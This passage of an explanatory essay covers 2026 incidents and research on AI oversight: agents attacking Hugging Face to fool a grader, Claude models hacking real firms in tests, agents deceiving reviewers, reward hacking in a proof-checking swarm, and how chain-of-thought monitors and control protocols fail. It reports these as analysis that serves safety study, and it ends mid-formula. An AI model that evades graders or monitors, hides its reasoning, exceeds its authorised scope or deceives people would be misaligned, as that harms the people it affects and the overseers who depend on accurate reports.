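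Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The new version has a few absolute prohibitions but gives more space to explaining reasons. Anthropic asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining human oversight, ahead even of its other ethical values. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a version of Claude could have bad values without knowing it. The constitution therefore allows for the possibility that Claude will not have learned what Anthropic intended.

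Engineers turn written principles into training examples and grades, because a model does not execute them like a program. In constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Engineers use those choices to train another model, which supplies rewards for the final stage of training.

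*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's version, which teaches a model to recall the rules. The model receives a request together with the relevant rules and reasons about them in writing before it answers. Engineers keep the good examples, delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on what remains. Further training rewards answers that a grader with access to the rules judges to comply with them.

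In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across their tests. Some of that fall may be misleading, because the trained model more often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models misbehave less when they know they are being tested.

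### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work alone, without access to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained private data.

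According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they expected a grader to read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), said instead that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

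METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' work. It also found that 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro predicted. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

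METR's report contradicts Yann LeCun's claim that the agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked them to do. Each agent was instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent's justification for going on was "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it.

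Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI quotes ones that called it unethical and left. Others objected inconsistently. One agent asked the board whether it could send a dataset's owner a polite email requesting access, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack anyway. METR found between three and six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

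The strongest evidence that the agents learned something OpenAI did not intend comes from their training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The training then reinforced this behaviour. The agents also communicated without authorisation more often, and OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which they were supposed to work in teams.

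Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would not have done that, and nobody had told these agents to help unfamiliar agents that had different tasks. This fits Turner's argument that rewards shape habits without necessarily becoming a system's goal.

Plenty of evidence also points to human carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its importance. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than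 a day before the breach.

The test also left many agents with an impossible task, an enormous budget and no approved way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The lack of monitors explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they headed for Hugging Face. Another OpenAI finding comes closer to explaining that. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of public ChatGPT, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100. The tendency was therefore not a fixed aim that overrode every instruction, although the result does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment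 as of security, and the evidence supports both parts of that conclusion.

METR's inquiry did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model used by about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

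According to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals, a fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. OpenAI has answered some of these questions about itself, but METR did not check the answers.

### Anthropic's misinformed models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The exercises, much like OpenAI's, required the models to find a flag on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

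A model that attacks a real company because its makers have told it the company is imaginary reveals little about its goals. What matters more is what each model did when the evidence began to contradict the prompt, and here the three models differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised, in all four of its runs, that the target was real. It carried on each time, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
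- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted beforehand that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks said 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although only after it had broken in.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the early part of every run but less convincing for Opus 4.7, because the false statement about internet access cannot explain why a model continues after recognizing that the statement is false. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledged that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

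In September, Anthropic published a reassessment that contradicted the July explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek explains that Anthropic missed this incident in its first review because it overlooked a separate batch of transcripts.

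Anthropic also reported that its models had reasoned in a biased way. Mythos 5's use of the date looks like an example, because the model treated weak evidence as proof of whatever allowed it to continue the task. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that when researchers altered a test transcript to make the possibility of real harm clearer, the model recognised that possibility and kept attacking. Anthropic said that it did not know exactly what caused the bias, but that newer models showed less of it and more training could reduce it. The company found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents, so the resemblance to the Hugging Face case is limited.

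### The test at the AI Security Institute

In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, found that models had acted outside the scope of a test in 10 of 122 runs. It had tested seven models and identified 19 such actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

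In the most serious case, an agent used a false identity to try to get its code accepted into a software project maintained by real people. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, the agent pressured the human reviewers, altered earlier records when they questioned it, and considered using a second identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, states that the agents' attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

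Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Out-Law reports that, according to AISI, one possible cause was that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI, by contrast, said that the test prompt had prohibited the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

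According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but the agents' initiative still surprised it. As in the care-home problem, the test specified success but did not list prohibited actions, such as deceiving strangers. A human contractor would not usually need that prohibition in writing. The case shows that Mythos 5 could not be relied on to be honest without it, at least with its safeguards reduced. The test was not designed to show how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

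### A model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This case is weaker evidence about the model than the others, because it comes from a newspaper's account of internal tests, and no one has published how often or how seriously the model overstepped. But the usual excuses are less convincing here, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training, tightened its test environments and begun rewarding models for stopping safely when a task was impossible. If the report is right, those measures had not produced a model that OpenAI was willing to release. The company did see the problem before the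 launch and changed its decision.

### How often does this happen?

The three incidents with published counts give very different rates:

| Source | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's agents | Tens of thousands | About 700 in the Hugging Face attack | At most 3.5%, assuming at least 20,000 runs |
| Anthropic, July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

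The figures measure different things. AISI gave every agent a hacking task and an open connection, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably had no real target. OpenAI's overall rate is low because most of its agents never found the message board. Of the agents already on the board when the attack began, nine in ten joined in. The circumstances seem to matter more than any general rate of disobedience.

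These figures also don't measure how often a customer's assistant will exceed its instructions. All three come from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, which should raise the rate. But developers run their models so often that even Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 would matter if it carried over to ordinary work. A company with a million runs a day would have about 43 such cases daily.

Anthropic's search for its September assessment is the widest so far. It covered about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic had Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of comparable severity.

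## Can people oversee systems more capable than themselves?

Anthropic had little choice but to use Claude for that search, because a person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 400 working years. Some of what models do is also hard for people to judge, however much time they have. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

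### When checking is easier than doing

People often judge work they could not do themselves. A hard sudoku can take an evening to solve, but anyone can check a finished one by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program can then confirm that each step follows from the ones before, without being able to find the proof itself. Computer scientists call the problems whose solutions are quick to check NP. Most of them believe, though nobody has proved it, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

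A large difference in ability between an AI system and its overseer hardly matters when the work is easy to check, but some work is not. To judge a 20-year plan for an electricity grid, the overseer has to predict how prices, weather and politicians will behave, which is most of the work of making the plan. Delayed effects cause a similar problem. A tutoring program may raise this term's marks but leave pupils less able to study alone, which the school would discover only after renewing the contract.

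Deliberate flaws are harder to find than honest mistakes, because whoever plants them can hide them where the checker won't look. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that a dishonest supplier can train a classifier, such as one that approves loans, so that a tiny secret change to any application reverses the decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a customer who can only run the classifier has no practical way to find even one input that reveals the flaw.

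### Help for weaker judges

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems. Researchers proposed the main ones between 2018 and 2023.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Suppose one of them defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The judge could never check every step, but the other debater can point to the faulty one, and the judge has to check only that. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who could otherwise settle only problems in NP can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably includes much harder problems, such as working out who will win from a given position in many board games.

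In a small experiment on debate, a program acting as the judge identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models that could read a story, with judges that could not. Human judges answered 88 percent of questions about the story correctly, against 60 percent without the debate. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Results were mixed when the debaters were simply more capable than the judge, which is the case that matters most here.

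In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found a deeper problem with debate. A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into 100 smaller claims without knowing which is wrong, and the honest debater cannot find the error either. If each claim looks 99 percent likely, a judge may accept them all, even though 100 independent claims with those odds have only a 37 percent chance of all being true. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the second debater estimates the probability of each smaller claim instead of finding the false one. The honest side can then win without doing far more work than its opponent, but the proof requires that small errors in those probabilities do not change the final answer.

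Another method is to break the task into parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. In this method, a person divides a hard question into easier ones and gives them to copies of a model. The person combines the answers, and the developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps with harder questions. OpenAI researchers used a related method in 2021 to summarise whole books. Models summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each stage without reading the book.

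Some faults appear only when the parts are considered together. Each clause of a lease may be fair on its own, while two clauses 30 pages apart together let the landlord keep every deposit. A reviewer who sees one clause at a time will approve them all.

An AI system can also write critiques for a human judge. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not describe. By 2024 OpenAI had trained a critic for computer code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring errors. These critics sometimes report problems that do not exist, so the person still has to judge the critique.

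In weak-to-strong training, the weaker party supplies the training examples, and developers hope that the stronger model will learn what the examples were meant to show without copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) measured success by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct answers. If those two scores were 60 and 90 percent, for example, a score of 81 percent would close 70 percent of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, provided they also rewarded it for trusting its own confident answers. It closed much less of the gap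 when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. They also warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's.

Researchers have since applied these ideas to everyday software work. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) covers programming by telling an AI what to build. It describes proposals in which coding agents criticise each other's contributions, weaker supervisors judge small subtasks, and monitors run throughout development. The survey's stated aim is for oversight to increase in proportion to an agent's autonomy.

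### How wide can the gap be?

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight deteriorates as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They treat oversight as a contest between the two and rate each with an Elo score, as is done for chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, a player who is *d* points ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

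Each model gets an Elo score for general ability and separate scores for its ability to oversee or to evade oversight. The researchers assume that the separate scores rise in a straight line with general ability between two limits. Below the lower limit, a model does very badly at the task, and above the upper limit, more general ability doesn't raise its score. They checked this assumption on a version of Nim, a game in which players take counters from piles, and then fitted it to four contests between models: the party game Mafia (in which some players hide their roles), a debate before a judge, a search for a backdoor hidden in computer code, and a wargame.

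They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, checks the next. Adding steps makes each check easier, but a failure at any step ruins the chain. In an invented example of this trade-off, the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, and the task favours the overseer by 400 points.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
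|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four steps works best here, but it still fails two times in three. The researchers calculated that, for a gap of 400 general points, nested oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. Success rates were lower for stronger systems.

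These percentages are estimates for particular games and would change if the rules did. The model assumes that one number captures general ability and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. It also assumes that the overseen system is trying to win, so it describes a hostile system better than one that makes occasional mistakes. Still, the spread between 9 and 52 percent suggests that designers can gain a lot by choosing tasks and rules that favour the overseer.

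### Too many actions to read

An overseer who understands everything an agent does can still miss harm by checking only some of its actions. Suppose reviewers read a random 2 percent of an agent's actions and always recognise harm. They have a 2 percent chance of catching any one harmful act. If the agent commits 50 such acts, they have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of catching at least one. Random sampling is a reasonable way to discover a bad habit, such as padding invoices, but a poor way to prevent irreversible harm, since on average 49 harmful acts will go unread before the reviewers find one.

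The number of actions AI agents take is growing quickly. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (Frontier, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If each agent took one action a minute, reading 2 percent of those actions at 30 seconds each would require 300 people on duty at all times.

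Anthropic instead had automated monitors check actions before the agents carried them out. Monitors can catch far more harmful actions than random sampling while leaving people much less to read. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. If a monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful actions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, people will have about 1,010 actions to read. A random 2 percent sample would give them 20,000 and include each harmful action only one time in fifty. The monitor can also hold an irreversible action until a person has looked at it. These benefits depend on the 95 percent detection rate, which developers measure on misbehaviour they already know about.

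*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in companies, claims that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially." It starts from an old principle of cybernetics, that a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the thing it controls, and writes the requirement as

*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*)

*H* measures variety in bits, *A* is the agents' behaviour that needs regulating, *O* is the oversight system, and the last term is the uncertainty about *A* that remains once *O* is known. The right-hand side can never exceed *H*(*O*), so the condition holds for a negligent overseer as well as a careful one and cannot show that either will fail. An overseer also does not need a separate response to every behaviour. "Allow" and "stop" may be enough, and the hard part is deciding which to use.

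*The CASE Framework* is sounder in its practical suggestion that each team in a company should supervise the agents it uses, and that the company should measure how well people perform in drills where they have to override an agent. It also cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires oversight by people who can interpret a system, intervene and override it. A reviewer who approves thousands of actions a day may formally meet that requirement without providing effective oversight.

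*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that people concentrate on decisions, which are rare, and leave software to check the far more numerous individual changes. Agents may propose a new decision, but an accountable person has to approve it. This works as long as someone can tell which changes are important. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts, which could easily have looked like a routine change in a list.

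### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitorability is how well observers can tell what a model is doing and why. Since 2024 it has depended heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Chain of thought was METR's main evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A model's written reasoning is informative partly because of how the model is built. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. A long calculation does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this as one reason monitoring works. The other is that models are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

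He also lists four ways to lose this advantage. Reasoning could drift away from readable English. Developers could train on the reasoning directly, affect it indirectly through other training, or build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on the subject by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, an unusual collaboration among competitors.

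A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. The model could omit the hint partly because using it takes little reasoning, so monitoring written reasoning should work better on complicated schemes than on simple shortcuts.

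Direct training is the most tempting of Korbak's four dangers, because a developer who sees a model planning to cheat will want to penalise the plan. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025. With enough training, the model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and iterated amplification, describes a wider version of the problem in lectures reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

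OpenAI has tried to keep a rule against supervising the reasoning process. Pachocki says the company hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would put pressure on it to look good. But in September 2026 he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing" for models of the GPT-6 Astra class. He gave three causes:

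- Reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better basic training has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The last of these is probably the hardest to fix, because it is a side effect of the progress developers want. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* reports that OpenAI added further monitoring of Astra's behaviour, but this cannot recover reasoning that a model no longer needs to write down. *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the essay, calls the situation alarming. Pachocki is hopeful about improving the written reasoning and about monitors that read a network's internal activity. He also says that Astra is significantly better aligned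 than its predecessor. He may be right on both counts, but weaker monitoring makes an improvement in alignment harder to confirm.

Pachocki went further in an essay OpenAI published on 22 November. He expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. He thinks AI will also help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with how much it could speed up basic training. He therefore proposed that developers agree on capability limits, measured partly by perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this was only a proposal and that companies had made no such agreement.

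### Models that recognise tests

Developers test models to learn how they will behave in real use, but a test only shows how a model behaves during the test. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at noticing artificial data, obstacles that seem deliberately placed, and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. Newer models may therefore recognize test environments that earlier models did not.

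OpenAI studied models that reason a lot about what an evaluator wants and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite, that a model would behave better when it recognises a test. Perhaps a model that believes the test is about solving the task treats the warning as part of the puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. But a developer who uses test scores to estimate how often a model will misbehave could get an estimate that is too high or too low.

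OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by having new models continue real conversations while another model simulates the tools. It also runs auditor agents, which search for situations where a model misbehaves, then vary those situations and try again. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Each discovery can become a regular test. The auditors can try far more situations than any team of people, but no one knows how many failures they miss.

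### Automated alignment researchers

If AI can audit other AI systems, it might also be able to repair them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to work on, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

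The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several conversation turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. For deception, the agents' best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers.

This is the most encouraging result in the field so far, but much of the success came from working on failures that were already "well-characterized", as the title puts it. Deception and flattery had public benchmarks, so the agents could try a method, read the score and try another. People had done the difficult job of defining the failures and finding a way to measure them. Like the finished sudoku, the agents' work was easier to check than to produce. The experiment doesn't show how agents would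 handle a failure that nobody has learned to measure, or one that makes every available score look good.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, considers the larger plan of using AI labour to improve society's ability to handle alignment. The problem is that people would need to trust the automated researchers before they had the methods meant to make such systems trustworthy. Starting with measurable problems reduces the trust required, and Chen and colleagues make it more plausible that this first stage could work.

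### A conference of a hundred agents

Google DeepMind researchers saw what can happen when the score itself is faulty. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues released in September 2026, describes a simulated mathematics conference. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had different mathematical specialities. They were meant to work together on 71 problems and had a shared library, private messages and a public message board.

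The problems were written in formal language and a program checked the proofs, so this should have been a nearly ideal case for oversight. But the checker was lightweight, and when the agents reached the harder problems, one found a flaw in it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a post that refers to "local notation hacks". Formal languages let users define their own symbols, so an agent could presumably write a statement that looked like the original conjecture but meant something trivial.

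The agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the shared library automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. Agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs, learned how they worked and copied them. Nine percent of the agents ignored the rules from the start, and another 5 percent cheated after first refusing. One of the agents that had first refused reasoned that the threat of punishment in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequences. Sixty-two percent never noticed the cheating and were still working honestly when the problems ran out.

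The remaining 24 percent of agents inspected the fake proofs, warned their peers and complained to the organisers. Clark describes one that asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems, while suspecting that the whole conference was a test of alignment. Several agents, including some that had exploited the weakness, sent in technical reports on it. But skybrian notes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was monitoring the complaint box, and Frontier adds that people read the complaints only afterwards.

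In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, METR found no agent that tried to report the misconduct. One reason may be that the conference gave its agents somewhere to complain. The models and tasks also differed, so one run of each isn't enough to establish the reason. Still, the two cases suggest that honest agents can be a useful source of information, and that developers could waste that information if nobody is able to respond within half an hour.

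A case study also cannot show whether other agents cheated because they saw the fakes or would have found the hole anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this question through controlled experiments on teams of coding agents. The researchers planted a record of a teammate's cheating and changed one detail at a time, such as how many accepted cheats the record showed or whether an audit had reversed the acceptance. In other experiments, they placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where the honest agents either kept silent or posted warnings. A company could run similar trials on its own agents before deciding how much to rely on their honesty.

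### Who checks the checker?

Using one AI to watch another is already normal. AI systems grade most of the behaviour that developers reward in alignment training, according to Pachocki, and METR relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the evidence about OpenAI's agents. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned." This offers some support for the practice, because a mostly honest checker catches far more than no checker.

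A second monitor adds less protection if it tends to miss the same harmful acts as the first. If one monitor misses 5 percent of harmful acts and a second, independent monitor also misses 5 percent, only 0.25 percent will get past both. But if the second misses half of the acts that the first one misses, 2.5 percent will get past both, ten times as many. Two copies of one model may miss nearly all the same acts. They won't necessarily fail in the same way, since the hundred agents at the conference ran on the same model and still behaved quite differently from one another. But most of those agents did overlook the same fraud.

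Developers can instead monitor a model with a weaker one that they have more reason to trust. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues treated GPT-4 as if it might sabotage its code, and had the less capable GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious that code looked. Human reviewers would then inspect only the most suspicious programs. This avoids relying on an untrusted model to check its own code, but the monitor is again less capable than the model it checks, which is the gap that Engels and colleagues measured.

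People from outside the company can check it too. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not produce such subversion.
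- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Pachocki's September essay casts the most doubt on the last claim. The third claim depends on the last, because a record free of detected attempts means little if the monitors cannot detect them. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential evidence. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

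The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, is trying to reduce the need for trusted checkers. ARC wants mathematical tools that describe the algorithms inside a network as it trains and show whether its outputs look good "for the right reasons." With such a tool, developers could recognise a fake proof by how the model arrived at it, even if the proof fooled the checker. ARC still lacks several things it needs to build these tools, including a way to handle the messy range of real users' requests and a precise mathematical definition of the behaviour worth rewarding.

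## Who directs research when AI builds AI?

Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on reducing deception and flattery in models. The agents proposed training methods, ran them and read the scores. Developers do the same things when they want a more capable model, so AI that can repair models can probably also help to build stronger ones. If AI systems did most of that work and nobody chose what they investigated, people could lose control over the next generation of models even if every agent followed its instructions. People could keep that control if they still decided what to research and left the rest of the work to the agents.

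Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of the growing use of AI in research inside AI companies. Some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming and that people will find the results harder to understand and control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software that researchers have always used.

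### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of AI building AI in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

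Good's argument shows that such a machine could improve on itself, but not how quickly. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, and each design takes twice as long as the one before. If the first design takes a month, ten designs take about 85 years and produce a machine only about 2.6 times as capable as the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned of a sudden explosion, asked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) how much more intelligent a system can become by using each gain in intelligence to improve itself further. Paul Christiano expected a more gradual start. He argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI, but still worth using, before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one year, which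 would be gradual only compared with Good's explosion.

The early examples fit Christiano's picture better. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the changes automatically and builds on the best. It sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Engineers, rather than AlphaEvolve, picked the calculation and wrote the test that scored each proposal.

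### When does improvement speed up?

Economists who study innovation have a simple model for Yudkowsky's question:

*g* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

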